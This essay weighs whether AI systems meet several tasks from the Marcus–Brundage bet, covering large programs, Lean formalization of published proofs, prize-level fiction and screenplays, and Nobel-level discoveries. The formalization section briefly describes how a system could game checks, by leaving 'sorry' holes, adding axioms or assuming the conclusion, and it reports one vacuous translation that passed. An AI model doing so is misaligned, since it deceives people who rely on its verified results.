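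Forecasters have been optimistic about the version of the task on Marcus's 2022 list. In September 2025, Metaculus gave AI a 95 percent chance of reliably writing bug-free programs of this length before 2030. That forecast appears among the similar questions listed beside *When will a free and public AI be able to write working* (LordNPython, 2023), which is about programs of 50,000 lines or more. A prediction market, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, stood at 80 percent in July 2025. Its creator replaced "bug-free" with "reasonably" bug-free because he thought the original was silly and untestable.

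The question with the stricter wording got the higher forecast, so the Metaculus forecasters probably didn't take "bug-free" literally. Both questions also allowed about two more years than the bet.

### A test for Task 6, and its standing

The judges could start with existing business programs that are little known and long enough. Office workers who use the programs but can't write code would describe what the programs do and answer the AI system's questions. The system would then build its own version without seeing the original. Other workers would use both versions for a month without knowing which was which, while professional testers looked for faults in both. The judges could then compare the system's work with human work without paying twenty teams of programmers.

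The system should have to write its own tests. The bet's cost ceiling is high enough to hire experts to build a good general harness beforehand, but if they also designed tests for each program, they would supply part of the specification. An AI that misunderstands the dentist may repeat the misunderstanding in its tests, so the program could pass them all and still be wrong. Separate agents for writing and reviewing would help only if at least one of them checked the work against what the dentist had said.

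On a strict reading, AI hasn't passed Task 6. The compiler had known faults from the start, and the port of Bun had at least 19 regressions even with an expert in charge. A system might occasionally write 10,000 lines with no bugs, but that would be very hard to confirm without a proof.

The lenient reading favours Brundage much more, because professional software also has many bugs. Bun's announcement of version 1.4 claims fixes for over 2,900 issues, and people used the earlier versions despite them. A current system could probably write a 10,000-line program that works about as well as good professional code if an expert gave it a clear specification. The Bun port was more than fifty times longer, although the AI had the old code to follow. Success is less certain when the description comes from a non-expert, and a judge who thinks Task 6 requires this should wait for a trial before giving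 Brundage the point.

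## Turning published proofs into a form a computer can check

In Task 10, an AI system has to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can verify. This is easier to judge than most of the other tasks, because a program can check the logic completely. But the program can't check whether the translated theorem means the same as the original, and AI systems still mistranslate theorems fairly often.

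### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most recent AI projects use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* uses a simple theorem to explain what a proof is: the sum of two even numbers is even. In words, if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n. In Lean, one can write:

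```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem, with two integers, the assumption that both are even, and the conclusion after the last single colon. The "obtain" lines name the integers' halves, m and n. The last line gives m + n as half of the sum and uses "omega", a built-in procedure, for the arithmetic. The definition of "Even" comes from Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proofs that mathematicians have built over years.

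A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check. Lean has had bugs, like any software, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

### From a paper to Lean

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical writing into such a language. The system first has to state the theorem, including conditions that the paper may have stated twenty pages earlier or not at all. It then has to find each definition in Mathlib or write its own. Finally, it has to fill in the steps that the paper skips because any specialist can supply them. The mathematician Floris van Doorn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a one-page textbook proof takes a person days or weeks to formalize, even if the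 library already has every concept.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the work goes into these preparations. It tested nine models on proving 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, mostly university courses. Experts had already written each theorem's statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of the theorems, adding its own definitions in 73 percent of its solutions and auxiliary lemmas (smaller results needed on the way) in 93 percent. This supporting material made up about 94 percent of the proof code.

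Models also depend heavily on running Lean, reading the errors and trying again. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 163 of 230 theorems with tools and feedback, but only 6 with no tools and a single attempt.

Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that they can work on something else first. A system could use this to cheat or give up, so a finished formalization can't contain any "sorry". It can't add new axioms either, because a system could then assume whatever it failed to prove.

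### A checked proof of the wrong theorem

*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for a correct formalization. Lean must accept the code, the proof must have no holes, the formal theorem must mean the same as the original, and the formal proof must follow the original argument. Lean can check the first two conditions, but the other two require separate judgment.

If a careless translation of the theorem above included "a + b is even" among the assumptions, Lean would accept a one-line proof that showed nothing about even numbers. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case like this. A published remark claimed that a moving point converges to a limit in a strong sense if a certain property holds. The AI's version left out the convergence claim and instead assumed the property and concluded the same property. An AI checker approved the translation,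 and Lean accepted the proof.

These mistakes are common. Jana and colleagues cite the ShadowBench benchmark, on which the best agent's Lean code compiled for 61.8 percent of research-level statements, but only 11.2 percent matched the original in meaning.

Human experts also make mistakes when they formalise theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean, without the proofs. After the team had reviewed every statement by hand, audits by AI models found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team corrected before release.

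For another seven papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. In one paper, a bound contains the logarithm of a size. That logarithm is zero when the size is 1, so the theorem must assume that the size is at least 2. A word-for-word translation of such a theorem cannot be proved. The system has to notice the omission and add the intended assumption, but nothing else that would make the theorem easier to prove. A judge who treated every added assumption as an error would fail some of the best translations.

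### How Litt and Davis narrowed the task

Taken literally, "arbitrary" would let a judge pick a paper that rests on thousands of pages nobody has formalized. Litt discussed his objection with Ernest Davis, who had framed the challenge, and Marcus and Brundage put the result in a footnote. A proof is eligible if it uses only theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or if the rest can be traced back to those libraries by reading at most N additional pages in other papers. The system has to formalize 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics, with no failures. The judges have final discretion.

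The footnote gives N as "TBA", and the bettors don't seem to have announced it since. Which papers are eligible depends heavily on it. Browning and colleagues rated the main theorems of 207 papers in the *Annals* by how hard they would be to state in Lean. They thought that 40 needed only definitions already in Mathlib, and they put 74 in the two hardest levels. But a theorem that is easy to state may have a proof that isn't eligible. Several of their 50 theorems are about finite groups and have elementary statements, but depend on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is more than ten thousand pages long. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes an AI system that works towards formalizing that classification. Until someone finishes formalizing it, those papers would be eligible only if N were enormous.

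"Existing libraries" has also become ambiguous. The company AxiomMath claims that its agents have formalized the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, turning about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of Lean (UA.News, *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*). If the judges count this formalization as a library, many more papers in that field become eligible, and the system gets far more material to build on. If they count only Mathlib, whole areas such as symplectic geometry remain almost absent, because Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state their theorems.

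### What 20 out of 20 demands

If a system formalizes each paper correctly with probability p, and the results are independent, its chance of passing is p²⁰.

| Reliability per paper | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 96.6% | 50% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

A system that gets nine papers in ten right would pass the rule of 18 in 20 suggested earlier about two times in three, but it would pass Litt and Davis's version only about one time in eight. Their version is easier than the original in its choice of papers, but it requires a system to be very consistent.

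A system's results on the 20 papers probably wouldn't be independent. When Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times on the same 72 theorems, each model got the same result every time on 69 of them. Failures seem to depend more on the kind of mathematics than on chance, so which papers are chosen could decide the outcome.

### How much people still had to do

In September 2025, AI still needed a lot of help with large formalizations. The company Math Inc. had used its agent Gauss for one, and Litt asked in an online discussion how much of the underlying text people had written. Poiroux explained that his team had refined the statements and proofs whenever the agent struggled, and had checked the critical Lean statements by hand (Topaz, Litt and Poiroux, 2025).

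By March 2026 one mathematician could direct a formalization project alone. One such project formalized a theorem in plasma physics in 10 days, according to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. It took 229 human prompts and about $6,300 in model costs, and produced 10,445 lines of Lean. These are the author's own figures.

*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that a system called Theo produced machine-checked proofs of the main theorems of seven published research papers, five of them from a leading computer science conference. Only two of the seven proofs used no axioms beyond Lean's own, so a judge would have to check what the other five assumed. Theo also exposed a gap in one of the conference papers. No system could validly formalize a proof like that as written, so the judges should replace any paper they draw whose proof turns out to be wrong.

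### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest project so far to formalize the known proof of a single theorem is Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community project to formalize it since 2024, with a grant of £1 million over five years.

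Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized the theorem's proof in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the theorems and shows which ones they can attempt next.

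Nobody wrote the proof by hand. Anthropic says that human mathematical input was limited to occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. Jana and colleagues describe a larger role for people, in which mathematicians supplied the formal target statements and stayed involved.

The result is credible, even though it comes from a company reporting on its own model. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard compiled the code himself and looked for tricks. An agent flagged about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, and he found only a harmless convenience. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

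The cost also fits the bet's terms. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, which The Next Web priced at $300,000 using Anthropic's rates for a comparable public model. That estimate excludes other costs, but the example in the terms allows $1 million.

Fermat's Last Theorem is much harder to prove than any theorem a judge would need to choose, but it is unusually easy to state. Mathlib already had the statement, and a program confirmed that Claude's version matched it, so the project hardly tested whether Claude can work out what an unfamiliar paper claims. The project is also only one success, chosen by the company, while Task 10 requires 20 in a row.

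### Formalizing a proof and finding one

Some of the most famous Lean proofs of 2026 are poor evidence for Task 10 because there was no published proof to translate. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, roughly 17 million lines of Lean long, that he had found with Claude. These results show that AI can write long formal proofs. But a system that gets stuck on its own proof can change the argument, while in Task 10 it has to formalize someone else's.

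Outsiders can at least build on such code. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) uses unmodified parts of a formalization by an internal OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the new Lean files under the author's direction.

The distinction is less clear when a model formalizes a known theorem in its own way. Arnal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 204 theorems when given the textbook that contained the proofs and 200 without it. The model had presumably learned much of this mathematics in training, and in some runs without the book it found shorter arguments that suited Lean better.

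*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes formalization that illuminates an argument from code that merely verifies the final statement. Task 10 asks for the conversion of proofs, so a strict judge could require the system to follow the published argument. A lenient judge could accept any valid proof of the right theorem, since that also shows that the theorem is true. But if the aim is to find errors in published work, a different proof doesn't show whether the original one was sound.

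### Tests that resemble the amendment

Nobody has published a test with 20 eligible papers from different areas. Bai and colleagues came closest, with 20 papers on mathematical optimization of 5 to 43 pages each. Their system, Paper2Lean, started from the PDF, listed every definition and result, and graphed how they depended on each other. Agents then translated the statements, compared them with the source, and proved them in order. The base model was GPT-5.6 Terra, from the generation before GPT-6 Astra.

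All 20 translations passed Lean's checks without holes. Four experts then compared them with the papers, two for each paper, and found 13 of the 20 entirely faithful. Bai and colleagues report 473 faithful items out of 494, or 95.7 percent. Their figures for the individual papers add up to 497 items, but that hardly changes the rate. The errors were concentrated in a few papers, with six in each of the two worst. If they had been spread at random, only six or seven papers would have had none.

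One source of error was a rule that let the system add an assumption after repeatedly failing to prove a statement. Adding one is sometimes right, as the *Annals* papers with missing assumptions show, but it also lets the system make a hard theorem easy.

The trial was easier than the bet's task in two ways. All the papers came from one field, and the researchers had prepared a library of background results for it, partly by having AI formalize sections of a textbook. Those textbook pages would presumably count towards N.

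Browning and colleagues' challenge covers many fields but leaves out translating the theorem statements. They posted their 50 theorems on a public leaderboard in August 2026, and by 2 October people had submitted accepted proofs of 40. One system, Axiom Prover, had proved all 40. Nobody controlled the amount of computing, the number of attempts or the human help. If a judge had drawn 20 of the 50 theorems at random that day, the chance that all 20 had been solved would have been about 0.3 percent.

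In *AutoformBench*, all nine models failed on 59 theorems, but each could spend at most $200 per theorem. The bet's cost ceiling would allow far longer runs.

### A test for Task 10, and its standing

The judges could combine the two designs. They would draw 20 papers from different fields, all published after the system was finished, and give the system only the papers, the libraries and the permitted background pages. Lean would check the proofs, and two specialists per paper would compare the theorems as stated in Lean with those in the paper. Before the draw, the judges would have to set N, name the libraries that count, and decide whether a paper passes if its main theorem is right or only if every lemma and remark is right too.

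That last choice could easily decide whether the task counts as completed. The mistranslated claim about a moving point was in a remark, and most mathematicians would still consider the paper formalized if everything else were correct.

Putting Task 10 among the tasks at the limit of human ability made sense in 2024, because formalizing research took specialists months or years and few knew more than one or two fields. No person could now match the speed of the Fermat project. People must still confirm that a translation is faithful, although the audits of the *Annals* statements suggest that AI can help with that too.

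On a strict reading, AI hasn't passed Task 10, because its best result on whole papers is 13 out of 20 in a single field. A lenient judge might accept correct main theorems with a few slips elsewhere, since experts got 11 of 50 statements wrong before the AI audits. Current systems can probably meet that standard for papers close to Mathlib.

Even the strict standard may be met by the end of 2027. Suppose a system translates 65 percent of papers perfectly, as Paper2Lean did, and nine in ten of the faulty translations are repaired after a separate AI audit. The system would then get 96.5 percent of papers right, which gives it a roughly even chance of getting 20 out of 20.

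## Prize-level books and screenplays

Task 7 requires an AI system to write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction", and Task 8 requires it to write "Oscar-caliber screenplays", in both cases "with little or no human involvement". There is no equivalent of Lean for checking the results. Brundage can't win unless AI succeeds at Task 7, 8 or 9, so the outcome may depend heavily on how the judges interpret "caliber".

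### What "caliber" could mean

Taken literally, a prize-level book is one good enough to win, but winning depends on much besides quality. Under the Pulitzer Prizes' instructions, the jury in each category sends the board three nominations in alphabetical order, without saying which it prefers. The board can accept, replace or reject them. In 2012 the fiction jury nominated Denis Johnson's *Train Dreams*, Karen Russell's *Swamplandia!* and David Foster Wallace's *The Pale King*. None got a majority of the board's votes, so the board awarded no fiction prize. In 2023 it gave the prize to two novels. These results are poor evidence that no American published a Pulitzer-level novel in 2011 or that exactly two did in 2022.

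Suppose that twenty novels in a typical year deserve the prize about equally, and the board in effect picks one at random. Someone who wrote one such novel every year for ten years would have a 40 percent chance of winning at least once and an 80 percent chance of being among the jury's three nominees at least once. If the judges required a book that would win, they would usually fail a writer who was good enough.

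The Oscars have a further complication, because voters see the film and don't have to read the script, so the acting and directing can make the writing seem better or worse than it is. Members of the Academy's writers' branch choose the nominees, and the whole voting membership picks the winner.

The judges could instead ask whether readers can tell AI's work from that of past winners, but this test would penalise originality. The 2026 fiction prize went to Daniel Kraus's *Angel Down*, about First World War soldiers who find a fallen angel. KIOS's *Here are the 2026 Pulitzer Prize winners* (2026) notes that Kraus tells the whole story in one sentence. According to Antena 3's *Premiile Pulitzer 2026* (2026), the novelist Ben H. Winters praised the book but wasn't sure that a novel ending in a comma really ends. Anyone comparing it with earlier winners would have picked it out at once. A careful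 imitation of Marilynne Robinson would do much better on this test, even though few juries would nominate it.

The fairest meaning of "prize-level" is probably a work that an experienced jury would seriously consider nominating if it didn't know who had written it. That is far above ordinary professional writing. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post claimed that AI could already write screenplays better than 99 percent of humans. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that AI is near prize level, because most humans have never tried to write a screenplay.

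### Neither prize accepts an AI author

An AI system can't settle the matter by openly winning a Pulitzer, because the Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements* limits entries to authors who are US citizens or permanent residents, or whose longtime primary home is the United States. But anyone can submit a book for $75, and genre novels and self-published books that exist in print are eligible.

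These guidelines, which cover books published in 2026, don't mention AI. Since 2024, journalists who enter for a Pulitzer have had to disclose their use of AI, and The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI use* reports that the rule will extend to books in 2027. Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, told Nieman Lab that the news industry now better understands where AI is appropriate. She said it might not be appropriate, for example, to write or edit work with AI if that work could be considered for a Pulitzer.

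The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has gone further. In its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, it said that generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and told voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. A year later, its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) made screenplays ineligible unless humans wrote them. The Academy can also ask filmmakers how they used AI. The media scholars Binns and Thomas (2026) point out that the rules don't ban AI completely, so a screenwriter can presumably still use a chatbot for research. But the less a human contributes to a script, the better it fits Task 8 and the less likely it is to be eligible.

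The judges shouldn't hold entry rules against AI, because those rules don't affect how good a script is. Marcus and Brundage asked only about quality and human involvement, so the judges will need their own test.

### Non-fiction and adaptations

Task 7 covers non-fiction as well as fiction, so a system that writes superb novels has done only half of it. The Pulitzers have four non-fiction categories for books. One of them, memoir or autobiography, is effectively closed to AI because the book must be factual and an AI has no life of its own to record. Yiyun Li won that category in 2026 with a memoir about the deaths of her two sons, and a similar book by an AI system would be fiction.

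The guidelines require books in the other three categories (history, biography and general non-fiction) to be "appropriately documented". Brian Goldstone won the 2026 general non-fiction prize for *There Is No Place for Us*, which follows people in Atlanta who work long hours but have to sleep in their cars or stay with friends. An AI system could conduct interviews by phone, but a book like this depends on someone gaining people's trust and seeing how they live. If human reporters did that and handed over their notes, they would have done a large part of the work. Giving an AI completed interviews seemed fair for the obituaries in Task 3, but that task doesn't restrict human involvement.

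Jill Lepore's *We the People*, the 2026 history winner, is a more realistic model, because a history of the US Constitution can draw heavily on printed and digitised documents. Newsrooms already use AI to search this kind of material. A record eight Pulitzer winners and finalists disclosed AI use in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* used an LLM to summarise thousands of public documents about floods in Texas, and the Associated Press used one to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology. In both cases AI found evidence, but people decided what to look for and what story to tell.

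Task 8 has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify an original story. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2025) gives separate awards for original and adapted screenplays. A system that adapts a good novel takes the plot, the characters and perhaps the best lines from a human novelist. Adaptation takes skill, but a strict judge could reasonably count the novelist's work as human involvement, an objection that an original script would avoid.

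### How much human involvement is "little"?

Several works written with AI have already won literary awards. Yu keeps a list of them in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, and how much humans contributed varies greatly from one work to another.

| Work | Award | What AI did | What the human did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Genome Tower*, short story | Hoshi award, Grand Prix, 2026 | Apparently only named a fictional disease | Wrote the story |
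| *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, novel | Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | Contributed to about one page of 143 | Wrote the rest |
| *Erinnerung*, short story | Hoshi award, Excellence Award, 2026 | Produced initial material | Repaired the logic, changed the ending, added the science |
| *The Land of Machine Memories*, short story | Chinese science-fiction contest, second prize, 2023 | Generated the title and the prose | Prompted it over 66 rounds |
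| *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*, web novel | AlphaPolis fantasy contest, Grand Prize, 2025 | Wrote a large majority, according to the author | The rest |

The first three clearly had too much human involvement for the bet. *The Land of Machine Memories* is harder to classify. Shen Yang didn't write the prose, but over 66 rounds of prompting he could reject what he disliked and ask for something better, which is a large part of an author's job. The award was also less impressive than it sounds, since 18 stories shared second prize and about 90 of roughly 200 entries won something.

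The web novel about tidying up is the closest of the five to Task 7. It is long and mostly AI-generated, and it won both the main prize and the readers' prize. AlphaPolis later cancelled the printed edition and the manga adaptation and changed its rules. Winning a popular fantasy contest is evidence that AI can help produce an entertaining serial, but the Pulitzer standard is very different.

Counts of AI-assisted winners can be misleading because a person may have written most of a winning story. At the 2026 Hoshi awards, a Japanese competition for short fiction that allows AI, organisers classified 491 of the 2,107 entries as partly AI-created, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One of those winners seems to have been *Genome Tower*, with its one invented name. An earlier entrant, Kamome Ashizawa, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. Ashizawa wrote most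 of the one that won a prize in 2022, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated.

Another of the 2026 winners, En Shijima, said working with AI felt more like choosing than writing. For the bet, any choosing the AI doesn't do itself has to count as human involvement.

Prompts need a limit too. A publisher might ask a novelist for a family saga of about 100,000 words set in Ohio, and the judges could allow a prompt like that. A prompt that supplies the plot, the main characters and sample pages gives too much help. Editing is less clear-cut, because prize-winning authors have editors too, and some make large changes. Gordon Lish cut several of Raymond Carver's stories by more than half. A lenient judge could allow the spelling and punctuation corrections that any manuscript gets, but nobody should reorder the chapters or rewrite the ending.

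The judges also need a record of how the system worked. The French-language novel *C'était ça ou mourir* by Thélyson Orélien won the 2026 Prix du Roman Fnac and reached the Goncourt longlist, but the Goncourt organisers removed it after allegations about AI. According to Yu, Orélien denied that a machine had generated any of the sentences. His publisher, Boréal, dropped him in October after an outside review reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of his working documents. Boréal still didn't know how much AI he had used. Even if an AI system wrote much of an admired novel, the book can't count towards the bet if its history is this uncertain.

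### What trained writers preferred

Controlled experiments avoid that uncertainty. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most relevant one, which compared 28 writers with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the writers were students or recent graduates of leading US creative-writing programmes. The task was to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, among them Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Marilynne Robinson. The writers and the models got the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

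The 28 writers then compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. A separate group of 516 college-educated general readers did the same.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the trained writers preferred the human passages 82.7 percent of the time when the AI models were only prompted. When the general readers were asked which passage was better written, they chose the AI passage between 50 and 62 percent of the time, depending on the model.

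The researchers then tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. For each author, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn such descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passages on which the contest was based out of the training data.

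After fine-tuning, both groups preferred AI:

| Readers | Chose AI for writing quality | Chose AI for similarity to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 70% | 80% |

These are estimates from the statistical model in the 2025 paper. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report 62 percent for the trained writers' overall preference.

The paper emphasises odds ratios, which make the effect look larger. For general readers' judgements of quality, the odds ratio is 5.42. It would be natural to think that they chose AI more than five times as often, but the figure divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose AI with probability p, the ratio is

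(p ÷ (1 − p))².

A ratio of 5.42 therefore corresponds to 70 percent, and the trained writers' ratio of 1.87 corresponds to 58 percent, only a modest preference.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing telltale features of AI prose, especially clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, so the bet's cost ceiling would not rule it out. Models fine-tuned on authors who had published a lot did no better than models fine-tuned on authors who had published less.

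This is strong evidence that AI can write a good page, but it falls far short of showing that AI can do Task 7. The real author had already decided what would happen in each passage, so the system didn't have to invent much. It competed against talented writers near the start of their careers, who were imitating someone else's voice for $75 a passage. Nobody asked the readers whether the AI's imitation of Robinson was as good as Robinson's own writing. But all three models were old by late 2026, and a newer one might do much better.

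Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a blind *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by AI and humans, and 54 percent preferred the AI passages. This result again comes from short passages, and the margin is small.

### From a page to a whole work

A 100,000-word novel is as long as about 220 of the passages in that experiment. Winning most comparisons between single passages doesn't show that a system could write a whole novel, because much of a novel's effect depends on connections between distant parts. A casual remark in the second chapter may become painful in the thirtieth, once the reader knows who was listening. A system could write both scenes well and still fail to connect them.

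Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that current LLMs couldn't sustain coherence, quality, theme and plot over thousands of words without help, though they thought LLMs would eventually be able to. Some models' context windows can hold an entire novel, and a harness can keep an outline and have other agents check each chapter against it. This should prevent most contradictions, such as a dead character reappearing, but it's less clear that it would produce a satisfying ending.

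Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at DeepMind built an early version of this method called Dramatron, which expanded a one-line premise into characters, then a list of scenes, then dialogue. Fifteen theatre and film professionals wrote scripts with it in 2022. They found it useful for generating ideas, but much less convincing as an author.

*Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool that researchers built with writers, summarises recurring complaints that AI fiction is repetitive and clichéd, with little subtext and moralistic, predictable endings. It also notes that newer models seem to be improving.

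Researchers can measure predictability. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports an experiment in which models continued short stories by professional authors. The researchers then measured how uncertain a model was about what came next in its own continuation and in the author's. The authors' continuations were consistently less predictable. The gap was wider in fiction than in other kinds of writing, and wider still for models with further training to follow instructions or to reason.

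Less predictable stories also tended to get higher quality scores, although the gain in score shrank at the extremes. This is only a correlation, and simply making a model choose stranger words could ruin a story. Still, it suggests one reason chatbots write dull fiction. Their developers train them to give the sort of answer most users expect, even though good novelists often surprise their readers.

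This weakness can be hard to see in a single sample, because a reader may enjoy one hopeful ending but be tired of them by the fifth. Task 7 refers to "books" and Task 8 to "screenplays", both plural, so the judges have good reason to read several works by the same system and check whether it keeps telling the same story.

The Swiss director Peter Luisi made the feature film *The Last Screenwriter* (2024) from a screenplay he credited to ChatGPT, and a London cinema cancelled the premiere after complaints. The film shows that an AI script can reach production, but Luisi chose this one because an AI had written it, so his choice is poor evidence of its quality.

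### What writers think

Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, a Pulitzer finalist, who finds ChatGPT's voice polite and upbeat but says "great plots aren't predictable". Her criticism fits the results for prompted models well but those for fine-tuned models less well, since writers with much the same training as many novelists preferred the fine-tuned models' writing.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of those writers after telling them that they had preferred AI-written passages. Many said they no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing. Some decided that the value of writing lay in the process and the intention behind it, and wanted publishers to disclose AI use. AI threatens these writers' livelihoods, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its quality.

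Screenwriters disagree as well. Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, said on Facebook in January 2025 that ChatGPT's ideas for films were good and original, and that its notes on one of his old scripts were at least as good as any he had received from a film executive. Vince Gilligan, the creator of *Breaking Bad*, put a line in the credits of his series *Pluribus* to say that humans had made it. Neither man's view is much evidence about Task 8, because Schrader was praising ideas and notes, which are a small part of writing a script, and Gilligan was taking a stand about how people should make television.

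### Ways to judge a book or a script

The judges could rely on experts, a blind comparison with prize-winning work, ordinary readers or the market. With any of these methods, they could accept work that is below prize level or reject work that meets it.

| Test | How bad work could pass | How good work could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expert jury | Elegant sentences distract jurors from a weak structure | Jurors suspect AI and mark the work down |
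| Blind mixing with past winners | A close imitation blends in | An original work stands out |
| Reader preference | Readers reward prose that is easy to follow | A demanding book loses votes |
| Sales | People buy it cheaply, or out of curiosity about its author | A small press publishes it and few people hear of it |

Sales are the worst guide to whether a book is prize-level. Paul Harding's *Tinkers*, published by a tiny press, had sold modestly before it won the Pulitzer in 2010, and people already buy self-published AI novels on Amazon.

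Reader preference is better, but general readers barely agree with one another. Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of the fine-tuned passages, kappa was 0.12 among general readers and 0.67 among trained writers. When giving reasons, general readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and how the imagery served the meaning. The trained writers' criteria are much closer to those of a Pulitzer jury.

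An expert jury that reads blind is therefore the best choice, provided it has suitable human work for comparison. Jurors would recognise famous books, so publishers could lend them proofs of forthcoming books by past Pulitzer finalists before any reviews appear. Pulitzer juries already read proofs of books due out late in the year. For Task 8, past Oscar nominees could lend unproduced scripts.

The system might write three novels, three works of non-fiction and three original screenplays, each from a one-paragraph commission, and would have to submit all nine. Jurors would read everything to the end and name the works they would consider nominating. Marcus's original wording was "at least occasionally", so the system shouldn't have to succeed every time. One novel and one work of non-fiction that do as well as the finalists' books would be enough for Task 7, and one such screenplay would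 be enough for Task 8.

### Where Tasks 7 and 8 stand

On a strict reading, AI hasn't passed either task. Its clearest successes are 450-word passages with the content supplied. The longer works that won prizes either were written mostly by a human or won contests with much lower standards.

On a lenient reading, the judges could allow a few failed manuscripts and light copy-editing, but they would still need at least one book of each kind, or one screenplay, that a serious jury would want to nominate.

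Task 8 is probably the easier of the two to achieve by the end of 2027. A screenplay is perhaps a quarter as long as a novel, and it needs no interviews or archives. But the fine-tuning results may help Brundage less here than they appear to, because they concern prose style, and a script contains little prose that the audience will hear. A script depends mainly on structure, dialogue and what the characters leave unsaid, and a contest between 450-word passages with a fixed plot hardly tests structure.

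## Nobel-level scientific discoveries

Task 9 requires an AI system to make what Marcus calls "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", with little or no human involvement. It now has the most impressive evidence of the three prize-level tasks, although it sounds like the hardest on the list. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, whereas nobody has shown that AI can write a book a Pulitzer jury would want to nominate.

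### What Task 9 demands

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used it for the shared theories, methods and standard examples that lead scientists in a field to ask some questions and ignore others. Most research takes place within a paradigm. In a paradigm shift, a new paradigm replaces the old one, as when astronomers stopped putting the Earth at the centre of the universe.

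Many Nobel prizes have gone to work that didn't shift a paradigm. The physicists who found the Higgs boson in 2012, for example, confirmed a theory that most of their colleagues already accepted. A strict judge would require a discovery to be both important enough for a Nobel and paradigm-shifting, because Marcus used both terms. A more lenient judge could treat "paradigm-shifting" as emphasis and require only Nobel-level importance.

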